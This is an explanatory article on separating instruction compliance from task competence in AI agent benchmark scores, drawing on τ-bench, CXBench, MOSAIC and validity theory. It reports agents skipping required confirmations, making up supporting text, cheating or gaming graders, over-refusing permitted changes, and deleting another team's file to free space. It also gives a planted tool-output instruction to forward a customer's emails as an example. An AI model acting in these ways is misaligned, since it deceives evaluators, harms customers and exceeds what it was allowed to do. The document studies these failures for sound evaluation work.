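# Separating instruction compliance from task competence in agent benchmark scores

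## What an agent benchmark score contains

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it, called the harness. The model acts over many steps through tools, such as a database search, a booking function or a web browser. The harness supplies the model's tools, prompts and step limits. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scorer. The scorer, which can be a program, another model or a person, turns the record of an agent's run into a score. Developers usually publish a single percentage for each agent.

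An agent can fall short on a task because it could not do the work, or because it did the work but broke a rule in its instructions. A single percentage does not distinguish these failures, and some scorers count the rule-breaking run as a success.

The score also depends on the harness. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. A harness that blocks unconfirmed purchases will make almost any model appear to follow a rule about confirming them. The guide also distinguishes the transcript of a run, which is everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Task results can mostly be checked from the outcome, while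 compliance with many rules can be checked only from the transcript.

### One booking, two rules

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a reservation to a later flight. The agent can look up the reservation, search for flights and make the change. The rules require it to list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer before changing any booking, and forbid it from changing the flights on a basic economy ticket.

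Both rules come from the benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. The agent gets a policy document and a set of tools. The booking tool does not check the fare rule, so the agent can make the forbidden change. When the conversation ends, the scorer compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The score is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

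This scorer checks the fare rule but not the confirmation rule, although both are in the same policy document. An agent that changes a basic economy flight fails because it leaves the database in the wrong state. An agent that changes an eligible flight without asking still passes if the customer would have agreed, because the database ends up correct. Yao and colleagues warned that a full score might not be sufficient for real success, and gave the example of an agent issuing a return without the customer's confirmation.

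The τ-bench paper also reports a test that gives some idea of how much the score depends on reading the rules. When the policy was removed from the agent's prompt, the score of GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense. A good part of GPT-4o's airline score therefore depended on having the rules. The test doesn't quite measure obedience, because the policy also contains information, such as baggage allowances, that an agent needs to get the result right.

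Those scores are out of date. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reported in 2026 that frontier models routinely score above 80% on its airline, retail and telecom tasks. But the gap in the scoring remains. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses the airline tasks from the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, and keeps τ²-bench's reward unchanged. A language model judges whether the agent complied with the policy, but its verdict has zero weight in the final score.

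### Four ways a run can end

Task competence is the ability to bring about the result a task asks for. Instruction compliance is following the stated rules about how the agent may do the task, what it must avoid and what form the result must take. A constraint is one of these rules that a scorer can check separately from the result, such as "Get an explicit yes first". Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, a method for auditing agents, treat completion and compliance as separate questions because a booking agent can book the trip, write nothing harmful, and still skip the confirmation before payment.

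A run is a strict success only if the result is right and the agent kept every constraint. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in business software, uses the same term and reports compliance beside it. Leaving aside disputes over what counts as compliance (the maintainers of τ-bench have altered 29 of the 50 airline tasks in its latest version, by the count in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026)), every run falls into one of four cells:

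| | Every rule kept | At least one rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Result right** | Strict success | Right but rule-breaking |
| **Result wrong** | Wrong but compliant | Failure on both |

Now take two invented agents and give each of them 100 runs at tasks like the booking change.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and compliant | 60 | 60 |
| Right but rule-breaking | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong but compliant | 40 | 0 |
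| Wrong and rule-breaking | 0 | 5 |
| **Strict success** | **60%** | **60%** |
| Completion rate (result right) | 60% | 95% |
| Compliance rate (every rule kept) | 100% | 60% |

The two agents tie on strict success. Agent A never broke a rule but got the wrong result in 40% of runs, while Agent B nearly always got the right result but broke a rule in 40% of runs. Scoring only the result would give Agent A 60% and Agent B 95%, making Agent B seem far better.

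The tie is possible because strict success counts only one of the four cells. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the shares of runs in those cells, in the order of the rows above, so that they add up to 1. Strict success is *a*, completion is *a* + *b* and compliance is *a* + *c*. If *a* = 0.6, the other 0.4 could be divided in any way among *b*, *c* and *d*, so completion and compliance could each be anywhere from 60% to 100%, though they cannot both be 100%. A reader who has all three rates can recover the whole table, but strict success and completion alone give only the sum of *c* and *d*.

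### The same table with real agents

Real agents are less clear-cut than A and B. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, and scored the result and the process separately. Of the 840 runs, 582 (69.3%) reached the right result, but only 116 (13.8%) also passed every process check. The other 466, more than half of all runs, reached the right result but failed at least one process check.

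Their figures contain a tie much like the invented one. Both gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3.6-plus passed both checks in 15.0% of runs, but their completion rates were 61.7% and 70.8%. That difference is 11 runs out of 120, so some of it may be luck. Two other models, glm-5.1 and deepseek-v4-flash, tied on completion instead, at 77.5%, but passed both checks in 21.7% and 13.3% of runs.

The published rates for one model, gpt-5.4, are enough to fill in all four cells. Of 120 runs, 25 reached the right result and kept every rule, 52 reached the right result but broke a rule, 1 reached the wrong result but kept every rule, and 42 failed on both. The third outcome, Agent A's typical failure, hardly occurs here. One possible reason is that a run that stalls early never reaches the disclosures that the process checks require, so a single breakdown can make the agent fail on both scores. If so, the way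 the benchmark works partly links the two scores, whichever model is tested.

The cell counts also depend on the scorer's accuracy. On 120 runs that Yu and colleagues used while developing their judge model, the model agreed with a human expert 88% of the time, but the expert rejected about three in ten of the runs it had passed on process. The exact count of strict successes is therefore uncertain, though a gap of 466 runs is much too large to be due to scorer error alone.

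Researchers have found similar gaps when rechecking runs of τ-bench and its successors. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench and found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had passed. Counting those runs as failures changed the ranking of the models. The paper defines violations broadly, including false statements to the customer about data or policy, so the figures are probably higher than a count of broken instructions alone. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) relabelled runs of two small models on τ³-bench, the current version, because the benchmark's own checks do not establish compliance with every policy. It found at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. These counts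 include both failed and successful runs. The labels are majority votes among three language models, and they matched human labels on 27 of 30 sampled runs.

### Who draws the wrong conclusion

Strict success alone gives an airline no basis for choosing between Agent A and Agent B, because the better choice depends on whether the airline's own software can enforce the rules. If the software can refuse any change that lacks a recorded yes from the customer, it may be able to prevent much of Agent B's rule-breaking, which would make the agent's 95% completion rate very attractive (though some of the 35 runs that were right but broke rules might fail once the agent had to ask). If the rules concern what the agent tells people, such as required disclosures or promises it must not make, software can do less and Agent A looks like the safer purchase. Completion rates alone are a worse guide, because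 a buyer would choose Agent B and learn only after signing the contract that it breaks rules in 40 of every 100 runs.

A laboratory can mistake better compliance for greater competence. Suppose a new version of Agent B scores 80% on strict success, up from 60%. The developers may have fixed only its habit of skipping confirmation, in which case completion stays at 95% and the agent can do no more than before. Agent A had no broken rules to fix, so the same rise would require 20 more correct results per 100 runs. Plotting strict success over time as a measure of ability therefore mixes gains in competence with gains in compliance, in unknown proportions.

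An evaluator deciding whether to trust an agent to follow important rules needs its compliance rate. Agent A's strict success rate of 60% could suggest that it breaks rules, but it broke none in 100 runs. The evaluator also needs the completion rate, since an agent that refuses every request will break very few rules.

### From scores to the properties behind them

Splitting the score sorts the runs but does not yet show what the agents are like. Agent A's 40 wrong results might come from a lack of skill, or from excessive caution that makes it refuse changes the fare rules allow. Agent B's 95% might be partly due to its rule-breaking, if skipping a step makes a task easier to finish. Psychologists have long dealt with this kind of problem, and their vocabulary applies well here.

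A construct is the unobserved property that a test's designers want to measure. Task competence and instruction compliance are constructs, and the observed completion and compliance rates may or may not reflect them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and warned that unmeasured skills, such as instruction following, can confound what a benchmark is meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular output format, which can make a model fail a question it could otherwise answer correctly.

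The other terms go back to Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree. If a program that checks tool logs and a person who reads transcripts rank a group of agents similarly for compliance, the two measures converge.

Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different constructs agree less than measures of the same one. Campbell and Fiske argued that a test can fail by correlating too strongly with a test from which it should differ. Their example was a test of "social intelligence" whose parts correlated no better with one another than with the parts of a mental alertness test, so there was little reason to think it measured anything separate. A compliance score that only tracked task completion would be open to the same objection.

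Method variance is variation in scores that comes from how a construct is measured rather than from the construct itself. In data that Campbell and Fiske reprinted, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, so sharing a rating procedure mattered more than sharing a trait. Method variance can easily affect agent benchmarks too, because completion and compliance scores often share a harness, a simulated customer and sometimes a judge model. Campbell and Fiske's remedy was a table of correlations among several traits, each measured in several ways.

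Researchers can therefore test whether task competence and instruction compliance vary separately. They need a scorer that records both in the same runs, and a panel of agents (the set on which they compare scores) varied enough to show a difference. Agents like A and B might be common, with some strong on results and others on rules. Or the agents that finish the most tasks might also follow the most rules, so that a single general ability explains nearly all the variation in both scores.

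## Defining task competence and instruction compliance

Task competence and instruction compliance are hard to separate even in definition, because an agent learns its task from an instruction. An agent that is told "Move my booking to the later flight" and books the wrong flight has, in one sense, not followed the instruction. Defining compliance as everything an agent does on request leaves task competence with no separate meaning, while limiting it to formatting rules excludes the confirmation rule in the airline example, which is probably the rule the airline cares about most. The boundary is partly a convention, so benchmark designers have to set it before they score any runs.

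### Result and constraints

A workable convention defines the result as what the requester wants to have at the end, such as a changed reservation, a summary with the right facts, or a program that passes its tests. The constraints are the other instructions that a run could break, whether they concern form, procedure, permission or prohibition. A quick check is to remove a sentence from the prompt and ask whether the same outcome would still be correct. If a prompt asks the agent to move a booking and sets a word limit, removing the limit leaves the rebooking just as correct, so the limit is a constraint. Removing the request to move the booking would leave no outcome to judge, so that request defines the result.

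| Instruction | Where it falls | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| "Move my booking to the later flight." | Result | The booking is unchanged or on the wrong flight |
| "Keep replies under 100 words." | Constraint on form | A reply of 140 words |
| "List the details and get an explicit yes before changing a booking." | Constraint on procedure | Changing the booking without asking |
| "You may offer a voucher of up to $50 for a long delay." | Permission | An $80 voucher (offering none breaks nothing) |
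| "Do not change the flights on a basic economy ticket." | Prohibition, but borderline | Changing the flights |

Apart from the two τ-bench rules, these are simple illustrations. The fare rule is borderline because it fails the strike-out check: removing it changes the right ending for a basic economy ticket from an untouched booking to a changed one. An agent that breaks the rule therefore loses on both completion and compliance. In a benchmark full of such rules, the two scores would move together even if the underlying properties were unrelated. The simplest remedy is to count the rule as a constraint and to separately analyse the tasks where it determines the ending.

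Designers of educational tests have long faced the same problem. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) uses the term "construct-irrelevant difficulty" for cases such as a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading that poor readers score too low. He adds that what counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" in the American mathematics teachers' standards. Similarly, a strict output format contaminates a score meant to measure only task competence, but it belongs in a score for how well an agent works inside a larger software system.

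### Whose instructions count

The fare rule also involves two parties who want different things. An agent that refuses to change a basic economy flight disobeys the customer but obeys the airline. Similarly, an agent that refuses a harmful request disobeys the user but follows the developer's policy. Text planted in a tool's output can create the same conflict. If a web page contains the sentence "Forward the customer's emails to this address", an agent that ignores it disobeys whoever planted the text but stays loyal to the user's request. A score that counted obedience to any instruction would reward an agent for forwarding the emails.

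Compliance therefore needs a ranking of the parties. A common one puts the standing instructions of the company that runs the agent (the system prompt) above the user's messages, and gives no authority to text that arrives through tools. An agent complies when it keeps the constraints set by parties with authority, and follows the higher-ranked party when they conflict. The ranking matters for interpreting benchmarks of harmful requests and planted instructions, where an agent scores well by declining to do what somebody told it. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats such conflicts as a separate problem from following many rules at once, and cites *IHEval*, a benchmark that tests conflicts between the system prompt and the user's message.

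### Unable to comply, or able and not complying

Two agents might break the confirmation rule for different reasons. One has twenty rules in its prompt and loses track of this one as the conversation grows. The other can restate the rule and follows it on easy tasks, but skips it when the customer is impatient. A compliance rate counts both failures the same way. A shorter policy or a reminder may fix the first agent, while the second probably needs different training, or software that blocks the unconfirmed change. People often call the second kind of failure unwillingness, though the word need not imply anything about what the agent wants.

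Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, draw a similar line between capabilities and propensities, which are systematic tendencies to behave in some way. They list norm compliance among the propensities. The difference shows up in the mathematics. For a capability, they use a standard formula for the chance of success on a test item:

P = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

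Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* sets how sharply success rises around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, leaving aside a scaling factor:

P = σ(*a*(*θ* − *L*)) × σ(*a*(*U* − *θ*))

Success is now likely only when the tendency *θ* lies between a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*. This seems to describe rule-following in the airline example well. An agent with too little of the tendency makes ticket changes that the rules forbid, and one with too much refuses changes that the rules allow. If *U* is so high that no agent ever reaches it, the second curve equals 1 and the formula reduces to the one for a capability. Whether compliance behaves like a capability or a propensity therefore depends partly on whether more of it ever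 makes success less likely.

Their experiments do not answer that for compliance, because they measured four other tendencies, such as risk aversion and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. For those, propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone. Their use of easy tasks, built so that lack of ability would not explain a failure, does carry over well. If an agent breaks a single clear rule on a task it always completes, inability is a poor explanation. Repeated runs also help, since an agent that follows a rule in one run out of ten has shown that it can follow it. Experiments that add or move rules while holding the task fixed go further in separating compliance from competence.

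### One kind of compliance or several

Purpura's team at Capital One built a benchmark, MOSAIC, to measure compliance separately from task success. Each prompt asks for one of four kinds of business writing, such as a marketing email, about one of eight products, and adds between 1 and 20 constraints from a pool of 21. The same constraints appear with every task, so a model's score on a constraint depends less on how well it handles one subject. The 4,000 prompts spread each constraint fairly evenly over list lengths and positions. Programs check the constraints on format, vocabulary and sentences, and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, checks the rest. The judge's agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94.

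The abstract counts five models, but the results cover seven, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Compliance varied enormously by type of constraint. Every model scored above 99% on avoiding contradictions, while between 42% and 81% of responses hit a target level of reading ease. Three of the formatting rules show how differently the models behaved:

| Model | Lists with dashes only | Paragraphs of 2–4 sentences | Body of 2–3 paragraphs |
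|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 88% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 87% | 76% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75% | 91% | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 82% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 64% | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | 34% | 62% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 7% | 87% | 95% |

DeepSeek-R1 8B can surely write a line that starts with a dash, so its 7% score looks more like a formatting habit than an inability. The scorer may also play a part, because it fails any response in which fewer than half the lines start with a dash. The effect of adding constraints looks more like inability. Nearly all the models complied less once a prompt held more than 15 constraints, and the drop was steeper for the two that Purpura and colleagues describe as designed for reasoning. Compliance also varied with a rule's position in the prompt. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed early rules more reliably, while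 Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones.

Purpura and colleagues conclude that compliance is not a single capability. This is plausible because the models rank in a different order on different rules. Differences in difficulty alone would not establish it, since an arithmetic test also has easy and hard questions. The rankings of the seven models on the two paragraph rules are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. Within Qwen3's own responses, however, compliance with the same two rules correlated at +0.78, so we cannot infer from a correlation across one model's responses whether models that are good at one rule are good at another. The paragraph rules are also only one pair out of 210, and they conflict with each other, because fitting a text into fewer paragraphs makes each one longer.

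*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 58 new constraints that a program can check, and found that most models had overfitted to the small set of constraints in existing benchmarks. A general skill at following instructions should have carried over better. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that turning on a model's reasoning mode can make it worse at particular constraints, a loss that isn't visible in overall accuracy.

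For now, it seems sensible to report compliance separately for each kind of constraint. A general tendency to comply could still underlie them all, but finding it would take many more models and a wider range of rules. MOSAIC consists of single writing tasks, and most of its constraints concern form or style, so it offers little evidence about rules such as asking before a purchase. Its requirement that product features and prices be accurate is arguably part of the task result.

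### How often benchmark designers define their construct

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues suggests that designers often leave such questions open. Its 29 expert reviewers, who read papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, found that 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, either because many definitions were possible or because no clear one existed, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Reviewers could differ on these judgments. On the 46 papers that two people coded, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

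About 61% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues treated their target as a composite of several abilities. One example is "agentic capabilities", whose components include alignment and structured output, so this definition of competence already includes part of compliance. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such components separately. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it should.

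### Three accounts of a valid score

Psychologists disagree about what makes a measure valid, and so about what that evidence should look like. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of validity and favors the oldest.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. To defend a compliance score, a researcher would first write down this network. The score might have to agree with a second compliance measure that uses a different scorer, fall as the number of rules grows, and correlate only modestly with task competence. Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough limits on a test's validity. If creativity is by definition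 independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. Likewise, if compliance is by definition independent of competence, and a compliance score correlates at 0.70 with competence, then about half of the score's reliable variance has nothing to do with compliance.

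They also insisted that the users of a test must share the network. If one person counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince one and not the other. Two evaluators will have the same problem with compliance if only one counts refusing a harmful request as compliant.

On the argument-based account, which Messick proposed and Michael Kane later refined, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. An airline that wants to rely on a compliance rate would need to show that the scorer recorded violations correctly, that the test rules represent the airline's own rules, that the agent behaves with real customers as it does with simulated ones, and that the rate is high enough for the job. Each claim needs its own evidence. The same score might be good enough for comparing two agents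 but not for letting either issue refunds unsupervised.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, argue that a test validly measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute produces the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes. For compliance, a researcher would have to find something inside the agent, change it, and show that the compliance score changes as a result.

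*RealControlBench* (2026) derives a direction in a model's internal activity from examples with an explicit instruction, such as one about capitalization or length. It then tests whether pushing the activity along that direction produces the same property in answers to new questions, with no instruction in the prompt. Success would show that the direction is a cause of one kind of output, but not that the model has a general tendency to follow rules.

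### Objections to relying on the network

Freiesleben rejects the causal account because it is hard to defend the claim that language models have attributes such as reasoning in this strong sense, and because interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours. He thinks the argument-based account gives too little guidance on what a construct is. A network avoids both problems, and researchers can fill it in easily by running the same models on many benchmarks.

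Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's reply that correlations are not enough, however large. Two compliance scores might agree because both judge models give higher scores to long, polite transcripts. Freiesleben answers that real causes would produce correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. That is true, but it does little to answer the objection, because the polite-transcript explanation would fit the network too. Experiments are also easier on language models than on people. A researcher can rerun the same model with one rule removed, or alter its internal activity, so there is less reason to rely on correlations alone.

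His case against the argument-based account is weaker, and he partly concedes this. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which he wrote with Sebastian Zezulka, holds that an argument-based approach can accommodate both networks and causal models. People will use compliance scores to decide what an agent may do unsupervised, so it seems a mistake to leave that use for later.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity through a nomological network, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. Compliance has less theory to build on than reasoning, the example Freiesleben works through. He can borrow an established theory of human cognitive abilities for reasoning, but a tendency to follow rules has no obvious place in such a theory.

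A more serious difficulty arises when the data contradict the network. Cronbach and Meehl allowed that the test, the theory or the experiment could be at fault, and Freiesleben advises suspecting the benchmark first. Suppose compliance and competence are distinct in the network, but study after study finds that they correlate almost perfectly. A researcher who blames the benchmark each time will never find out that the distinction is false. To avoid this, the researcher has to state in advance how high a correlation, measured with scorers that have passed their own checks, would lead them to abandon the distinction.

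## Checking what the scorer rewards

A correlation describes only the numbers a scorer produces. Two benchmarks whose scorers share a flaw, such as judge models that both favour long, polite transcripts, can agree closely without measuring task competence or compliance. A larger panel or better statistics wouldn't help, because the scores contain no information about either. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes the same point about biased tasks, where raters can agree perfectly on the runs and still measure something other than the intended capability. Researchers therefore need to check the scorer before they correlate anything, mostly by reading transcripts and rescoring runs.

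### Format and syntax gates

Many scorers use a program that looks for the answer in a fixed form, such as a number in a named field. If an agent works out the right number but writes it in a sentence, the program finds nothing and records a zero. A harness can have the same effect by ending the run when the agent leaves a bracket out of a tool call. These requirements act as gates, because an agent that fails one gets no credit for anything else it did. Some designers add gates on purpose. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests agents in games where the players' interests partly conflict, gives a zero to any episode with missing or invalid actions.

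Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, give some idea of how much gates could matter. They ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks and used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for particular behaviours. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, and CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed tasks. That figure covers any instruction, not just format, and a run can break an instruction and also be wrong, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on the share of failures that stated format rules could explain than to an estimate of it.

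Formatting errors and task failures can overlap heavily. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of everyday office tasks, found that among runs that did not pass, 75.0% had invalid formats and 95.4% failed to update a real tool, such as the calendar, correctly. At least nine in ten of the badly formatted runs must therefore also have had a tool failure, so a more forgiving format check would probably have changed few results.

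When the required format is a gate, the published score is *p* × *f*, where *p* is the share of runs in which an agent reaches the right answer and *f* is the share of those right answers that it puts in the required form. A hypothetical agent with *p* = 80% and *f* = 70% scores 56%, while another with *p* = 60% and *f* = 95% scores 57%, so the less competent agent ranks higher. Benchmarks with the same answer format also share *f*, so their scores can be correlated even if the tasks have nothing in common. If the compliance score also counts the format rule, one missing bracket lowers both the task score and the compliance score, which, like the fare rule, makes competence and compliance look more alike.

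A researcher can measure a gate's effect by scoring the same runs twice, once with the strict program and once with a person or model that accepts the answer in any readable form. The difference between the two scores is *p*(1 − *f*). The researcher can then use the lenient score as the completion rate and treat the format rule as one more constraint.

This works only if the prompt states the rule. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) reports CORE-Bench tasks that didn't specify how many digits a number should have, and one where the scorer rejected "light blue" because the expected answer was "blue". An agent that fails in this way has done the work and broken no stated rule, so its zero reflects neither its instruction compliance nor its task competence.

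Instructions can also conflict. Kapoor's team found that AssistantBench's instructions required agents to return a blank string if they could not find the information, while the harness's instructions required them to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the scorer counted the explanation as a wrong answer. AssistantBench's instructions also prohibit guessing. Following this rule lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, because they withheld answers even when they had found the right information.

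Tool syntax is harder to classify, because using tools is part of the work. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents on CORE-Bench and SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, almost never finished a run without a failed tool call, even when they succeeded. How the harness handles errors therefore matters a lot. An agent can recover if the harness returns an error message and lets it try again, but it fails the task if the harness stops at the first malformed call. *WideSearch* (2025), a benchmark of large web searches, reports that such failures were common in its runs.

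A format requirement can also produce false passes. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that had to extract values from technical datasheets and return them in a fixed data format. For Anthropic's models, the format applied only to the last message. The software serving Qwen, an open-weight model, enforced it from the first token, so Qwen could not start a tool call. Qwen filled in the required fields without opening the datasheet, made up the supporting text, and still passed the fidelity check on every claim. After the developers moved the format requirement into a tool call, Qwen used the tools about as much as the other models.

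### Credit without the intended work

Qwen's false passes came from a fault in the harness, but agents can also find shortcuts themselves. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call a benchmark's protocol valid if an agent cannot succeed without the capability being tested. For each run, they asked whether the benchmark allowed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the scorer gave credit as a result. They did not count cases where an agent opened a file it should not have seen but gained nothing from it.

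An audit of 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks used GPT-5.5 as the judge. On AutoLab, 24 of 36 runs (66.7%) had an exposed shortcut or scoring fault that affected the result. On Frontier Science, the figure was 331 of 494 passing runs (67.0%). No other benchmark exceeded 21.7%, and five had no cases. The AutoLab sample is small. If the 36 runs were a random draw, the true rate could be from about 50% to 80%. For five of the other benchmarks, the auditors had picked out suspicious runs in advance, so those rates do not measure how common the problem is. The judge probably missed some cases. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, 29 of its 31 positive findings were right, but it overlooked 9 of 38 real cases.

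Shao and colleagues measured score inflation by subtracting the score an agent gets without the shortcut from the score it gets with it. In the five cases with a usable comparison, the inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the shortcut, rather than the intended capability, accounted for roughly half or more of the maximum score.

An agent can take a shortcut through ordinary searching or file reading without breaking any instruction, in which case only the competence score is wrong. If the instructions forbid the shortcut, taking it raises the completion score and lowers the compliance score. When some agents in a panel cheat more than others, this would make competence and compliance look more separate than they are. A format gate creates the opposite bias, so a benchmark with both faults could show almost any correlation between the two scores.

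Government evaluators have the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Its US counterpart, CAISI, found cases in its own logs where agents had obtained solutions or gamed the grader.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, 62.8%.

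If a scorer rewards cheating, differences in how often agents cheat could easily outweigh differences in skill. For example, two hypothetical agents might each be able to solve 40 of 100 tasks without cheating. The first leaves the other 60 unsolved. The second cheats on 50 of them, and the scorer gives credit for half of those. The agents score 40% and 65%, so anyone who reads the scores as competence will see a 25-point gap between two equally skilled agents.

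Gray Swan's cheating rates cannot be used to correct scores on another benchmark because they come from its own scenarios. Its definition of cheating is also fairly broad. According to Faisal, it includes crossing a boundary the agent should respect, as when an agent freed up disk space by deleting a file another team was using. That is closer to a compliance failure, and it does not necessarily raise the agent's score.

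Reading transcripts is still the surest way to find shortcuts. Mohl and colleagues built automatic scanners for four kinds of benchmark flaw, and their F1 scores against human labels ranged from 0.14 to 0.74 (F1 combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect). They also calculated how many transcripts a person has to read. If 5% of runs have a flaw and a reader notices 80% of flaws, the chance of finding none in 75 random transcripts is (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)^75, or about 5%. Finding none in 75 is therefore fairly good evidence that fewer than 5% of runs have a flaw, and reading that many is manageable for most benchmarks.

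### Judging whether the agent complied

A compliance scorer can fail even when the tasks have no gates or shortcuts. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 runs on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, and two people labelled 120 of them for task correctness and policy compliance, among other things. Im compared four automatic scorers with these labels, weighting the 120 runs to represent the full set. The judge model was GPT-4.1 mini. The simplest scorer only checked whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change and left it alone otherwise.

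| Scorer | Agreement on task correctness | Agreement on policy compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0.818 | 0.653 |
| Judge model | 0.584 | 0.672 |
| Judge model given the policy | 0.622 | 0.671 |
| Check for a database change | 0.766 | 0.595 |
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.568 | 0.688 |

The last row is a baseline that labels every run "compliant" without reading the transcripts. After weighting, about 69% of runs complied with the policy, so the baseline matches the human labels about 69% of the time. None of the four scorers beat it, but they were not clearly worse either, since the baseline's 95% interval runs from 0.591 to 0.776. On task correctness, the benchmark's own scoring was 25 percentage points above the baseline. The same scorer can therefore be informative about competence but no better than a constant answer on compliance.

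A scorer can be useful even if it agrees with the labels less often than a baseline that passes every run. Suppose 69 of 100 runs comply, and a scorer catches 20 of the 31 violations but wrongly fails 22 of the compliant runs. The scorer agrees with the labels on 67 runs, while the baseline agrees on 69 but catches no violations. The scorer also flags 65% of the violating runs and only 32% of the compliant ones. Overall agreement doesn't show this difference, so it makes sense to report missed violations and false alarms separately.

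Im's results show how much these two errors can depend on the judge. In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a change to the database that the policy forbade. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, even with the policy in its prompt. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught all 11 when given the policy, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that humans had labelled correct in every respect. Consistency did not indicate accuracy, since GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs.

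The human labels are shaky too. The two annotators first agreed on compliance in 65% of runs, and in 74% after a meeting to settle the criterion. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both people gave their verdicts at random but at their usual rates. Kappa was only 0.306, which implies that *p*ₑ was about 63%. The annotators were Im and a colleague from the same organization, so outsiders might have agreed even less.

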